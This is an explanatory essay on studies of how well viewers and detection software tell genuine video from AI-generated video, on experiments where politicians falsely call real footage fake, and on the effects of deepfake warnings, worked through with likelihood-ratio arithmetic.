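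| Generator | Real clips that reviewers called real | Generated clips that reviewers called real | Likelihood ratio of "looks real" | Credence from even odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OmniWeaving | 71.9% | 19.5% | 3.7 | 79% |
| All nine together | 71.9% | 33.9% | 2.1 | 68% |
| Kling | 71.9% | 47.7% | 1.5 | 60% |
| Seedance 2.0 | 71.9% | 51.9% | 1.4 | 58% |

The verdict "looks generated" is slightly more informative. It divides the odds of authenticity by 2.6 for the average generator and by 1.8 for Seedance, which lowers a 50 percent chance of authenticity to 27 and 36 percent respectively. A viewer seldom knows which generator a forger would have used, but forgers can choose, so the Seedance figures are safer for a clip that somebody had a strong reason to fake.

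These ratios apply to whether a clip was filmed or generated, and whether the event happened is a separate question. In the example of the mayor who seems to punch a heckler, the viewer's credence was 47 percent when no check could detect generated clips. Over a million meetings, she received 500 clips of real punches, about 60 old or staged clips, and about 500 generated ones. Suppose she then examines the clips as accurately as an average RA-Bench reviewer, and the forgers use Seedance. About 360 of the clips of real punches look real to her, as do 43 of the old or staged ones, which were also recorded by a camera, and 259 of the generated ones. The punch happened in 360 of these 662 cases, so looking closely raises her credence from 47 to 54 percent.

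Asking friends to look at a clip as well helps less than it seems to. All three reviewers called the same 1,080 generated clips real. If their mistakes on each generator's clips had been independent, only about 780 clips would have fooled all three. Liang and colleagues then showed the 1,080 clips to two new reviewers, and one called 84 percent of them real and the other 67 percent. In total, 633 clips fooled all five reviewers, and half of those came from Kling and Seedance. Because some fakes fool nearly everyone, agreement among several viewers that a clip looks real is much weaker evidence than agreement among Babbage's independent witnesses.

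### Other viewers and other clips

RA-Bench's reviewers were students who each judged thousands of clips. Other tests have used more ordinary audiences and found similar or weaker performance.

Sarfraz, Karim and Kim (2025), in *Synthetic Realities*, showed the same 36 silent clips, half of them real, to 87 people, who judged them correctly 60 percent of the time. Viewers spotted 79 percent of the synthetic clips that LTX Video had animated from still images, but only 43 percent of those that Google's Veo 3 had made from typed descriptions. Each method used a different model, so the difference could be due to the method or the model. Viewers judged 64 percent of the real clips to be real, but only 48 percent of the real nature clips.

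In the study by Sarfraz and colleagues, viewers labelled about 36 percent of the real clips and 57 percent of the generated ones as AI, which is slightly less than half of all the clips. These totals don't support the paper's conclusion that people lean towards assuming a video is synthetic. The excess suspicion was mostly about nature scenes, which is still a problem for anyone who films a freak wave or a strange light over a mountain.

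*Sure Enough to Share?* (Xue, Qian and colleagues, 2026) used a larger sample of 973 American adults, recruited in November 2025. Each judged 18 silent clips of everyday scenes, half of them real and half generated by Veo 3, Sora 2 or Midjourney. Participants correctly identified 63.5 percent of the real clips and 61.5 percent of the generated ones.

Participants' confidence was a poor guide to their skill. The least accurate quarter were right 45 percent of the time and were 62 percent certain on average, while the most accurate quarter were right 82 percent of the time and were 67 percent certain. Each participant judged only 18 clips, so luck must have widened the gap in accuracy. Overconfident participants were also more willing to share clips they thought were real. If this also holds on social media, it helps convincing fakes spread.

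Shi, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *How do people watch AI-generated videos of physical scenes?*, tracked the eye movements of 40 people. The five-second clips showed physics demonstrations, wildlife, food and sport, with no recognisable people, and Veo 3.1 made the generated versions. In the first half of the session, participants only described what happened. In the second half, they judged whether each clip was AI-generated and were right 66.4 percent of the time.

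Where people looked depended on what they were trying to do, and hardly at all on whether the clip was real. In one generated clip, a burning stick bursts a balloon while the stick on a rotating stand turns into two sticks. People who were just watching looked at the balloon, and people trying to spot fakes looked more at the stand.

Liu, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Reality Perception Gap*, made the task harder by processing every clip to simulate repeated reposting. Their 225 volunteers correctly identified 66.9 percent of the real clips and 44.5 percent of the fakes. The 13 AI specialists among them identified a third of the fakes, a smaller share than the undergraduates did. With so few specialists judging only 22 clips, the study can't show that expertise is useless, but it gives no evidence that expertise helps.

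The same calculation as for RA-Bench gives these ratios:

| Study | Source of the generated clips | Real clips that viewers called real | Generated clips that viewers called real | Likelihood ratio of "looks real" | Credence from even odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues | Veo 3.1 | 69% | 36% | 1.9 | 66% |
| Xue and colleagues | Sora 2, Veo 3, Midjourney | 63% | 38% | 1.6 | 62% |
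| Liu and colleagues | Six generating and editing tools, after reposting | 67% | 56% | 1.2 | 55% |
| Sarfraz and colleagues | Veo 3, from typed descriptions | 64% | 57% | 1.1 | 53% |

The text of the eye-tracking study contradicts one of its captions on whether viewers more often accepted fakes or rejected real clips. Swapping the two error rates would change the ratio in the first row from 1.9 to 2.1.

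The choice of clips explains the differences between rows as much as the viewers do. In the Sarfraz study, designers made several attempts at each clip and kept the best. A forger would do the same, so the low ratios may apply better to a determined deception, and the higher ones to clips made in a hurry.

Older results don't show a steady decline in people's ability to spot fakes. Sarfraz and colleagues cite a 2020 experiment in which good face swaps fooled untrained viewers 75.5 percent of the time, so people were already bad at spotting the best fakes when fakes had to be built on genuine footage. Forgers can now invent more of the scene. Viewers may still do better when they know the face. *You Can't Spot a Deepfake?* (2026) reports that participants who judged clips of named people accepted 26.7 percent of the manipulated ones as genuine.

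Testing the same people on weaker and stronger generators shows the trend more clearly. Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026), in *Can You Trust What You See?*, did this with still photographs of the kind people submit in small disputes, such as cracked screens, spoiled food and receipts. They paired 200 real photographs with 1,200 images from six generators. The 136 participants, who had no forensic training, judged 20 pictures each and were right 64.8 percent of the time. They caught 93 percent of the images from Alibaba's Qwen-Image-Plus but only 48.5 percent of those from Google's Gemini 3 Pro Image.

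The second figure is a little better than chance, although Tan and colleagues describe it as no better. Random guessing would have labelled real and generated images synthetic equally often. The same people called 35.8 percent of the real photographs synthetic, and they were about 1.4 times as likely to say this of an image from the Google model.

Participants rejected just over half of the real receipts, often because the paper was creased or warped, although thermal paper does crease and warp. One participant rejected a flawless synthetic picture of burnt toast on a plate with fresh tomatoes because nobody would serve the two together. Four leading AI models all accepted it with high confidence. Accuracy fell from 72 percent among the quickest fifth of judgments to 61 percent among the slowest, probably because the slow ones were the hard cases. Confidence was a better guide to accuracy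 here than in the Xue study, since participants who chose the top of the seven-point scale were right 82 percent of the time.

### How detection software did

Detection programs usually give each clip a suspicion score, and researchers report how often a generated clip scores higher than a real one. Guessing would produce a result of 50 percent. Liang and colleagues ran seven purpose-built detectors on RA-Bench. The detectors had scored between 67.6 and 98.6 percent on earlier public tests, but on RA-Bench their average was between 43.9 and 57.3 percent, depending on the generator. In 26 of the 63 pairings of a detector with a generator, the result was below 50 percent, which means that the detector tended to give real clips higher suspicion scores than generated ones.

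General-purpose AI models did somewhat better. The best, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right about 63 percent of the time when real and generated clips counted equally, compared with 66 percent for the students. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 labelled more than 99 percent of the real clips as real, but also more than 95 percent of the generated ones. A "fake" label from GPT-5.5 is still some evidence that a clip is generated, because it labelled generated clips as fake at least three and a half times as often as real ones. A "real" label should barely change a viewer's confidence that the clip is real.

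The most accurate detector on RA-Bench, Skyra, relied on the times of video frames. Skyra is a language model trained to spot generated video, and its two versions averaged about 69 percent accuracy. It receives sixteen frames with the time of each one written beside it. When the researchers made one generator's clips last five seconds each, the share that the first version caught rose from 34 to 96 percent. When they replaced the times with frame numbers and left the pictures unchanged, its average accuracy on the whole test dropped to 54 percent. The effect probably arose because clips that ended at exactly five seconds in Skyra's training data were disproportionately generated, but forgers have no reason to make their clips that length.

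Detection gets harder once a video has been shared. Platforms recompress and shrink uploaded videos, which wipes out the faint pixel patterns that many detectors depend on. Liang and colleagues simulated this process on a subset of RA-Bench. Five set-ups based on specially trained language models, including Skyra's, caught an average of 46 percent of the fakes before the processing and 1.4 percent afterwards. They labelled almost every processed video real, so passing such a check is little evidence that a forwarded clip is genuine.

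Liu and colleagues tested 18 detectors on 10,000 clips after simulated reposting. They set each detector to wrongly flag one real clip in a hundred. The best detector caught 14 percent of the fakes, so its flag multiplies the odds that a clip is fake by 14. If one clip in a hundred is fake, the detector flags 14 fakes and 99 real clips in every 10,000, and a flagged clip has only a 12 percent chance of being fake. The absence of a flag multiplies the odds that a clip is real by only about 1.15.

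Footage of surprising events often comes from a shaky phone or a security camera. Liu and colleagues found that some detectors raised many more false alarms on real clips in which the lens kept refocusing, the picture was skewed or the image was grainy. For one detector, the false-alarm rate rose by 39 percentage points. Detectors that reason about what a scene contains missed more fakes when the subject was war, crime, an accident or a disaster. Liu and colleagues think this is because people expect genuine recordings of such events to have poor picture quality and chaotic movement.

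Developers of newer detectors report higher scores. *Learning Reconstruction Errors as Spatiotemporal Evidence for AI-Generated Video Detection* (2026) gives an average score above 92 percent after ordinary video compression. *Latent Advection Deficit* (2026) describes a detector whose score fell only from 85 to 84 percent under compression, but to 60 percent in a small pilot when the clips kept fewer frames per second. These gains may be real, but detectors often perform best in the papers that introduce them. *VIDEOVERITAS* (Tan, Lan and colleagues, February 2026) introduced a detector that outperformed earlier ones on several collections of clips, but it scored 56 percent when Liu and colleagues tested it on their reposted clips.

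Software might still help a human viewer if the two make different mistakes. In the photograph study, the four general AI models didn't call a single real photograph synthetic, so a "synthetic" verdict from any of them would be strong evidence that an image was generated. They detected only 6 percent of the images from the strongest generator, and they mostly missed the same ones, so running all four added little. Their errors overlapped much less with those of the human participants. In RA-Bench, however, Gemini detected about half of a comparable mix of generated clips but only a third of the 633 that had fooled all five reviewers. Because human and software errors can overlap in this way, multiplying a viewer's likelihood ratio by a detector's would exaggerate their combined weight.

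### From the test to the feed

Several of these studies showed viewers equal numbers of real and generated clips, which makes scoring easy but doesn't match what people see online. The proportion of real clips affects how often a verdict is correct, even if viewers' skill stays the same. In RA-Bench, one clip in ten was real, and 19 percent of the "real" verdicts were correct. If nine clips in ten had been real and the reviewers had made errors at the same rates, 95 percent of those verdicts would have been correct, but 77 percent of the "generated" verdicts would have been wrong. Test results can be used to calculate a likelihood ratio, but to judge a clip, a viewer also needs an estimate of the prior odds that it is real.

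Participants also know that they are taking a test. Those in *Evaluating Visual Realism of AI-Generated Videos with Eye Tracking* (2026) learned at the start that some of the clips were generated, and then judged ten generated and ten genuine ones. The eye-tracking results for the balloon suggest that people who expect fakes watch differently from people who don't. An ordinary viewer probably notices fewer fakes than these participants did, but also wrongly rejects fewer genuine clips. None of these studies measured which effect is larger, so it is unclear whether "it looked real to me" is stronger or weaker evidence in daily life than in the laboratory.

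The tests show clips without a source, a caption or other footage of the same event, which removes most of the evidence a careful person would use. An RA-Bench reviewer could not discover that the first frame of a generated flood came from a real video, whereas a fact-checker with a search engine might find the original in minutes. The tests therefore underestimate how well people can spot fakes when they check. They may overestimate how well people do when they don't check, because a forger can add a confident caption and a sympathetic story, which can be as persuasive as the picture.

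Tests that use short, silent clips also leave out some of what current generators can produce, including speech and scenes of up to half a minute. Longer clips give a generator more chances to make mistakes, but a familiar voice might reassure a doubtful viewer. RA-Bench specified lengths of two to eight seconds for its generated clips, while its real clips averaged ten, so length alone may have given some of the fakes away. None of these tests includes Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash or MAGI-2, which are among the newest models.

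People judge a picture partly by whether the scene makes sense, as the burnt toast shows. Someone who decides that a clip of the mayor's punch "looks generated" because the mayor would never do such a thing has already used the low prior, and applying it again would count it twice. The likelihood ratios in the tables are safe to multiply by a prior only when the verdict rests on visual details, such as melting hands or shadows that fall the wrong way. Outside the laboratory, viewers also hear from the people in the footage, who may have their own reasons for calling it fake.

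## Experiments on politicians who call real video fake

A politician shown in a damaging clip can admit to it, say nothing or call it fake. Researchers have run experiments in which the clip is real and the politician's denial is a lie. A fall in belief in the clip may still be reasonable, since people who can't tell whether it is real have some reason to listen to the person in it. It is easier to judge the results after working out how far belief should fall.

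### What a denial should do to belief

In the example of the mayor who seems to punch a heckler, a false-footage rate f of 0.0001 justified a credence of 83 percent that the punch happened, because 500 of every 600 such clips were real. Suppose that 60 percent of the mayors who threw the punch call the clip fake, as do 95 percent of those who didn't. The 600 clips then lead to 300 false denials and 95 true ones, so a viewer who hears a denial should lower her credence from 83 to 76 percent (300/395).

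The likelihood ratio of this denial is 0.6 ÷ 0.95, or 0.63. *A defense of Columbo* (2010), an introduction to probability in forensic work, calls this kind of ratio a "lie factor", the chance that a witness reports something when it is untrue divided by the chance that she reports it when it is true. A denial is evidence against the clip only if the innocent deny more often than the guilty, which makes the factor less than 1.

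The next table applies the same denial rates to different values of f. The last column is for a viewer who knows that the mayor has had every chance to call the clip fake and hasn't.

| False-footage rate, f | Credence before the mayor responds | Credence after he denies it | Credence if he declines to deny it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 98% | 97% | 99.8% |
| 0.0001 | 83% | 76% | 98% |
| 0.001 | 33% | 24% | 80% |
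| 0.01 | 4.8% | 3.1% | 29% |

When f rises from 0.00001 to 0.001, the credence drops by 65 points before the mayor says anything. His denial lowers it by another one to nine points. Most of the rational loss of belief therefore comes from the spread of fakes. A denial with a likelihood ratio of 0.63 can lower a credence by at most about 11 points. It has the most effect when the viewer starts slightly above one half, and very little when the viewer is already almost sure either way.

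A mayor's refusal to deny a clip is more revealing, because nearly every innocent mayor would deny it. A viewer who hasn't yet heard from the mayor doesn't have this evidence and should keep the figure in the second column.

A denial would be stronger evidence if guilty people rarely made one. If only 20 percent of guilty mayors called the clip fake, a denial would lower the credence from 83 to 51 percent. If 95 percent did, it would have no effect. As more guilty people deny real footage, denials become less useful to guilty and innocent people alike.

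Goldstein and Lohn (2024), in *Deepfakes, Elections, and Shrinking the Liar's Dividend*, point out that a candidate who personally denies a real clip may suffer a backlash if someone proves it genuine. This risk can help deter lying, but supporters or anonymous accounts can make the claim for the candidate at less risk. By the same reasoning, an anonymous account's denial should count for almost nothing. A denial should count for more if it includes details that reporters can easily check, such as a mayor's claim that he was in hospital that evening.

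Goldstein and Lohn also describe vaguer responses, such as the remark that nobody knows what to trust these days. A guilty politician can say this as easily as an innocent one. It reminds the viewer that f is not zero, which should not change her belief if she has already allowed for fakes.

### American audiences and four old scandals

Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024), in *The Liar's Dividend*, ran five online experiments with 15,287 American adults between February 2021 and November 2022 to test Chesney and Citron's prediction that politicians benefit from calling genuine evidence fake. Each participant learned about a real incident in which one of four politicians, two Democrats and two Republicans, had made an offensive or embarrassing remark. All four had left politics. In two experiments some participants watched a clip of about ten seconds while others read a transcript, and in the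 other three everyone read text.

Most participants then either read a reply from the politician or saw no reply. Schiff and colleagues had written the replies, and told participants so afterwards. Both versions dismissed the story as false. One, which the researchers call informational uncertainty, also stressed how hard it is to know what is true, while the other, oppositional rallying, blamed the politician's opponents. Participants then rated how willing they were to support, defend, vote for and donate to the politician. The researchers combined the four ratings and reported differences in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely people's scores are spread.

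Politicians gained support by calling a text story false. Across four experiments, stressing uncertainty raised support by 0.17 standard deviations, and blaming opponents raised it by 0.21. In the first experiment, 44 percent of readers who saw no reply said they would not support the politician, compared with 32 to 34 percent of those who read either claim. Party loyalty doesn't explain the whole gain, because blaming opponents raised support by 0.28 standard deviations in the politician's own party and by 0.17 in the opposing party.

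Claims that a video was fake were much less effective. In the first experiment, neither blaming opponents nor stressing uncertainty produced a detectable gain in support. When Schiff and colleagues repeated the experiment in November 2022 with 4,432 people, blaming opponents raised support by 0.14 standard deviations, but stressing uncertainty again had no detectable effect.

A small effect after video is still possible, although none was detected. The *Supporting Material for “The Liar’s Dividend”* reports the repeat experiment's results without the question about donations, which few people answer favourably for any politician. On that measure, a politician's claim stressing uncertainty raised support by 0.06 standard deviations after a video, with a margin of error of about 0.10 either way. The same claim raised support by 0.25 standard deviations after a text story.

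The two video experiments differed in several ways, and Schiff and colleagues can't tell which of these differences mattered. By the second experiment, the share of participants who had never heard of deepfakes had fallen from 22 to 8 percent. It took place just after the 2022 elections, when partisan feeling may have been stronger. It also recruited participants through a different service, and 96 percent of them passed both attention checks, compared with 44 percent in the first experiment.

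Denials may affect text and video differently because people start with different levels of confidence in each. Anyone can type a false quotation, so readers of an unsourced story may be unsure whether it is true, which is when a denial has the most effect. Viewers of a video in 2021 were probably much closer to certain that it was real. If so, better generators will make viewers less certain, and denials of video will work more like denials of text. Another possible explanation is that the politician in the video condition claimed somebody had made a deepfake, which is more specific and perhaps less plausible than calling a written story false.

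### Whether the audience believed the lie

Greater support for a politician doesn't prove that people believed the denial. In three of the experiments, Schiff and colleagues found that claims of misinformation did not significantly change belief in the scandal. They suspected that their question was ambiguous, since "the story" could mean the scandal or the politician's account of it. In the fifth experiment, which used only text, they asked whether the politician "really said" the words. Of the people who read no reply from the politician, 44 percent agreed, compared with 36 percent of those who read a claim of misinformation that stressed uncertainty and 35 percent of those who read one that blamed opponents.

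These figures are shares of people who agreed, not credences. If they were credences, the denial would have a likelihood ratio of about 0.7, close to the invented 0.63 in the mayor's case. A sensible audience might show about the same drop if it thought guilty politicians were somewhat less likely to deny than innocent ones. Participants moved away from the truth, but they had no way of knowing that, and the experiment gives little evidence that they overcorrected.

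It is also unclear whether politicians who lie gain more by claiming misinformation than by simply denying the story. In the third experiment, 2,996 people read a text story followed by a claim of misinformation, a plain denial or an apology. The claim of misinformation earned 0.10 standard deviations more support than the apology. It also did slightly better than the plain denial, but chance could easily explain that difference. Politicians may therefore have gained nearly as much from plain denials long before synthetic video existed.

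### German viewers and two slurred speeches

A smaller experiment found that politicians gained much more by calling real video fake. *Deepfake! A Liar’s Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, by Grohmann, Halle and Appel, used genuine clips of two American state politicians, the Texas Republican Dade Phelan and the Connecticut Democrat Robin Comey, slurring their speech. In early 2024 the researchers asked people recruited through German-language social media and a survey-sharing site to imagine finding one of the clips online with a claim that the politician was drunk. Participants then read a statement in which the politician either called the video a deepfake or apologised. The final sample was 182 people, nearly two-thirds of them students.

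Participants rated the politician's leadership ability from 1 to 7. Phelan scored 4.39 after calling the clip a deepfake and 2.97 after apologising. Comey scored 4.07 and 3.01 respectively. Overall, ratings were about 1.2 points higher after the lie than after the apology.

The deepfake claim also made people more inclined to think that the clip was manipulated. Those who read it scored 0.94 points higher on another scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant undecided. Each extra point on that scale was associated with a leadership rating 0.22 points higher, controlling for which statement the person had read. Grohmann and colleagues attribute the product of these two figures, about 0.2 points of the 1.2-point gain, to doubt about the video, and the remaining point to other causes.

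That division is less certain than the total. Grohmann and colleagues assigned the statements at random, but not the participants' opinions of the clip. Someone who thought the politician seemed competent may have been more willing to call the video fake for that reason, which would make 0.2 too high. A single question also measures belief imprecisely, which would tend to make the estimate too low.

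Even so, most of the gain probably comes from the apology lowering ratings. Slurred speech on video might come from tiredness, illness, medication or a slowed-down recording, but hardly any sober politician would apologise for being drunk. Viewers who rated the apologetic politician lower were therefore responding to strong evidence of drunkenness. Because every group read a reply, the experiment can't show how much of the 1.2 points came from the lie raising ratings and how much from the apology lowering them.

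People also judge politicians on grounds that have little to do with whether a recording is real. *Beyond Credibility* describes an experiment with 802 people in which a deepfake damaged their view of a politician even though they rated its credibility low. PsyPost's *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations* reports similar damage in a study of more than 3,000 American and Dutch adults. If a video that people distrust can still lower a politician's ratings, a rise in those ratings is weak evidence that people have stopped trusting the video.

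### Why the gains differ so much

Converted to the units that Schiff and colleagues use, the German gain is about one standard deviation, seven times their largest gain against video.

| Experiment | Evidence | What the politician did instead of claiming a fake | Gain from the claim, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schiff and colleagues, four experiments combined | Text | Said nothing | 0.17 to 0.21 |
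| Schiff and colleagues, October 2021 | Text | Apologised | 0.10 |
| Schiff and colleagues, February 2021 | Video | Said nothing | None detectable |
| Schiff and colleagues, November 2022 | Video | Said nothing | 0.14 when blaming opponents, otherwise none detectable |
| Grohmann and colleagues, early 2024 | Video | Apologised | About 1.0 |

The studies' different comparisons can't fully explain their different results. Schiff and colleagues compared a claim about video with silence, while Grohmann and colleagues compared it with an apology. But when Schiff and colleagues did use an apology, with text stories, the claim's advantage was only 0.10. The kind of offence may matter more. An apology for an insulting remark can win back some goodwill, whereas an apology for a slurred speech confirms that the politician was unfit for work that day. Grohmann and colleagues then asked about competence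 and reliability, which drunkenness at work puts in doubt.

The American participants also knew the politicians' parties and had their own loyalties, while the Germans were judging strangers they could never vote for and had little to go on except the clip and the statement. Familiarity with the clips may also have played a part. Grohmann and colleagues note that participants found half of the American videos somewhat familiar, and people tend to believe things they have encountered before.

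The German viewers also seem to have been unsure about video from the start. Even those who had read Phelan's apology, in which he accepted that the incident was real, rated his clip at 4.09 on the manipulation scale, almost exactly undecided. Such doubt makes a false denial easier to believe. The clips were in English, with pauses and slurring that a crude edit can imitate, which may have added to the viewers' doubts. Grohmann and colleagues collected their data long before Seedance 2.0 or MAGI-2 existed, and their result comes from one small sample. It shows that viewers can be persuaded to doubt a real video under favourable conditions, but it is a poor guide to how much an American candidate would gain from a false denial today.

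Outside an experiment, people also know who posted a clip and whose side that person is on. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026) examined reactions to a fake voice recording that an Israeli news presenter shared in March 2024, in which General al-Burhan, the head of Sudan's army, seemed to plot an attack on civilians. Most people distrusted it, but mainly because the story clashed with their politics, and few judged the sound itself. They were right to distrust it, but the same reasoning would have led them to distrust a real recording.

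### Verdicts from fact-checkers

A third party with no stake in the scandal should influence viewers more than the politician does. Suppose a fact-checker labels half of all false clips of the mayor as fake, along with one in fifty real clips. Of the 600 clips, the fact-checker labels 50 false ones and 10 real ones. A viewer who sees the label should lower her confidence that the punch happened from 83 to 17 percent, a far bigger drop than the mayor's denial justifies.

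In their second experiment, Schiff and colleagues gave some participants a true text story, the politician's claim that it was misinformation, and then a statement from a non-partisan fact-checking organisation that the politician had made the comments. The claim alone raised support for the politician by 0.08 standard deviations, and adding the fact-check removed the gain. The gain was small, so the test is weak. Participants also read the fact-check last, and few people still cared about the politicians involved. Outside the experiment, a politician can keep repeating the lie, and many people will never see the correction. Fewer than 2 percent of these participants clicked on the further advice about spotting fakes.

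A dishonest fact-check can do the opposite. Hameleers and Marquart (2023), in *It's Nothing but a Deepfake!*, showed 788 Dutch adults a genuine video in which the European commissioner Frans Timmermans argued for joint action on climate change. Some then read an invented fact-check that called the video a deepfake made by the climate lobby, others read a milder one that said the video contained inaccurate claims, and the rest read none. Unlike the German experiment, this one allows a direct comparison with people who read no fact-check, and the researchers asked about the video's credibility as well as about policy.

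Both false fact-checks made the video less credible by about the same amount, although participants found the deepfake accusation harder to believe than the milder one. In a pretest with 108 people, the video scored 4.37 out of 7 without a fact-check and 3.78 after the deepfake accusation. In the main experiment, the video was still less credible three days later. The drop was greatest among people who thought climate change was urgent, who had been the most ready to accept what Timmermans said. Support for the European Union's climate policy didn't change.

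Some of these differences may be noise, since two groups that saw the same material also gave significantly different ratings. But the general result fits the arithmetic. A genuine video lost credibility when an apparently neutral source called it fake, even though participants on average rated the fact-checks below the middle of the scale. An invented fact-check is only a page of text, so it costs much less to make than a convincing video, and a politician who wants to discredit real footage can have someone else publish the fact-check.

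## Experiments on warnings and the price of doubting too much

People publish invented fact-checks to discredit real footage, but journalists, teachers and platforms can discredit it by accident when they warn the public that video is no longer trustworthy. Such a warning helps when it stops someone believing a fake but does harm when the clip is genuine. Weighing the benefit against the harm requires judging how bad it is to believe a fake and how bad it is to doubt a genuine clip.

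### When to act on a clip

Let A be the loss from accepting a false clip and B the loss from rejecting a true one, where accepting means acting as though the event happened. Someone with credence c who accepts the clip has an expected loss of (1 − c) × A, because the event didn't happen with a chance of 1 − c. Rejecting it has an expected loss of c × B. Accepting is better when c × B is larger than (1 − c) × A, which works out as:

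c > A ÷ (A + B)

Suppose an emergency officer receives a phone video of water pouring through a cracked dam above a village. If ignoring a real flood is 50 times as bad as evacuating needlessly, she should order an evacuation whenever the probability of a flood is above 1/51, or about 2 percent. If she thinks the probability is 5 percent, she should evacuate the village even though she thinks the video is probably false.

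The opposite error is worse for a jury deciding whether to convict a man whom a video seems to show stabbing someone. The English jurist William Blackstone thought it better to let ten guilty people escape than to punish one innocent person. That makes A ten times B and sets the threshold at 10/11, or about 91 percent. The 83 percent credence in the clip of the mayor's punch, with f at 0.0001, would not be enough to convict.

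These losses can change as warnings are repeated. An officer who evacuates the village for every clip with a 2 percent chance of being real will be wrong 49 times in 50, and people will stop leaving their homes when warned. If this raises A from 1 to 5, the threshold rises to 9 percent.

Checking is a third option, and its main drawback is delay. Suppose the officer could telephone the dam's keeper, but the call would take so long that half the benefit of evacuating would be lost. With A at 1 and a credence of 5 percent, waiting has an expected loss of 0.05 × 25, or 1.25, compared with 0.95 for evacuating at once. She should start the evacuation and make the call while people are leaving. A court, by contrast, can usually spend months examining a file.

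Jurors overcorrect if they put the chance of guilt at 20 percent when the evidence supports 83 percent. Someone who accepts the 83 percent figure but votes to acquit is applying a high threshold for conviction, which is not overcorrection.

### How the mix of clips changes the price

The reviewers in RA-Bench, the test built from crisis footage, labelled 22.8 percent of real clips and 60.3 percent of generated ones as generated. Suppose a viewer with the same accuracy rejects every clip she thinks is generated. The next table shows the result for 1,000 clips. The last column is the number of real clips she rejects divided by the number of generated clips she rejects, which is the smallest ratio of A to B at which her rule is worth following.

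| Real clips among 1,000 | Real clips rejected | Fakes caught | Smallest A ÷ B that justifies the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 990 | 226 | 6 | 37 |
| 900 | 205 | 60 | 3.4 |
| 500 | 114 | 302 | 0.38 |
| 100 | 23 | 543 | 0.04 |

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the rule is worth following only when fewer than about 73 percent of the clips are real. The reviewers were worse at recognising fakes from Seedance 2.0, so if all the fakes came from that generator, the 3.4 in the second row would be about 5.

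A warning improves people's judgment if it raises the rate at which they reject fakes more than the rate at which they reject real clips. If it raises both rates by ten percentage points, it has only made people more suspicious. Among 1,000 clips, 900 of them real, they would then reject 10 more fakes and 90 more real clips.

### Early experiments on deepfake warnings

Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow (2022), in *The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes*, ran two online experiments in 2020. In one, 1,396 people watched an actor play a politician who would make doctors try essential oils on cancer before conventional medicine. About half saw the original recording and the rest saw a face-swapped version. Above the clip, half of each group also read a warning that computers can now make people appear to say things they never said.

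Participants then rated how strongly they agreed that the clip was a deepfake, on a scale from −3 to 3. The warning raised the average rating by 0.5 points for the deepfake and by 0.73 points for the real clip. The difference between these increases could be due to chance, but the results don't suggest that the warning helped participants tell the clips apart.

The other experiment used a genuine recording from a 2002 debate in which Mitt Romney promised to protect a woman's right to choose. All 1,925 participants knew that he was a Republican, so the clip was surprising. The warning raised the share who thought the clip was a deepfake from 24.2 to 34.6 percent. Romney had supported access to abortion, but later in the survey, people who had read the warning were 14.1 percentage points less likely to say that he ever had.

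Warnings probably have a smaller effect in ordinary life than in this experiment, because the warning appeared directly above the clip, whereas most people hear about deepfakes long before they see a suspicious video. The warning also gave no advice, and people who saw no warning couldn't tell the face-swapped speech from the original, so there was little detection ability for it to improve. Ternovski and colleagues limit their finding to alarmist messages of the kind then common in the press.

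It is harder to say how much of the added doubt was unreasonable. Someone who learns for the first time that deepfakes exist should raise her estimate of f and believe surprising clips a little less. But political deepfakes were uncommon in 2020, and hardly anyone would have faked an old debate about state politics, so a ten-point rise in doubt looks like overcorrection. The same warning would be better justified now, though far fewer people would be learning about deepfakes for the first time.

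Deepfakes may also lower trust even when viewers are given no warning about them. In *Deepfakes are here. These deceptive videos erode trust in all news media*, Vaccari and Chadwick describe a spiral in which fabricated clips leave people uncertain, uncertainty turns into distrust and then cynicism, and cynical people take less care over what they share. Their experiment, published in 2020, tested the start of this spiral by showing 2,005 British adults a deepfake of Barack Obama insulting Donald Trump. Some saw a short extract, and others saw the whole video, in which the comedian Jordan Peele reveals that he is supplying the voice.

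Between 15 and 17 percent believed that Obama had said it, whichever version they saw. About 36 percent answered "I don't know" after an extract, compared with 27.5 percent after the full video. People who were unsure also trusted news on social media less. By increasing uncertainty, seeing an extract lowered trust by about 0.015 points on a four-point scale. One video therefore lowers trust very little in this way, and the experiment can't show whether hundreds would lower it more.

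Later tests gave little evidence that alertness alone helps. Hedrih (2024), in *Experiment reveals limited ability to spot deepfakes, even with prior warnings*, reports a British study in which 21.6 percent of participants picked the deepfake out of five videos, compared with the 20 percent expected from guessing. People who watched only authentic videos reported something unusual almost as often as those whose set included a deepfake.

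### A lean towards doubt

Audiences may already doubt true reports slightly too much before anyone warns them. *Spotting false news and doubting true news* (Pfänder and Altay, 2025) combined 67 articles covering 194,438 people in 40 countries. On an accuracy scale from 0 (inaccurate) to 1 (accurate), participants gave true news items an average rating of 0.60 and gave false items that fact-checkers had exposed an average of 0.36. They therefore underrated true items by 0.40 and overrated false ones by 0.36.

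In the pooled analysis, participants told true news from false rather well, rating the two 1.12 standard deviations apart. They erred more towards doubt than credulity, by 0.32 standard deviations, and this bias was larger for headlines with pictures than for plain text. Participants leaned towards doubt by 0.58 standard deviations when an item favoured the other political side, and showed no reliable lean either way when it favoured their own.

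Pfänder and Altay argue that doubting true news may do more harm than believing false news, because people see far more true news. True items also far outnumber false ones in the upper rows of the table above. However, nearly all of Pfänder and Altay's evidence comes from headlines rather than video, and it depends on how researchers chose the false items. Three papers that took fresh headlines from news sites found instead that people tended to believe too much.

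### Warnings before a filmed confession

Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) tested warnings about deepfakes in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*. In April 2023 they showed Americans a one-minute clip, apparently filmed in secret in a bar, of a fictional official called John Carter admitting to taking a bribe. Some saw an actor's real performance and others a face-swapped version. Before the clip, some participants read a general reminder that deepfakes exist, some read that this video had been flagged as a deepfake, and the rest read nothing. Everyone then rated Carter's guilt and the clip's fakeness from −3 to 3.

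| Warning | Guilt, real clip | Guilt, deepfake | Fakeness, real clip | Fakeness, deepfake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.18 | 2.14 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| General | 1.49 | 0.73 | −0.18 | 0.18 |
| Specific | 1.29 | 0.62 | 0.97 | 1.88 |

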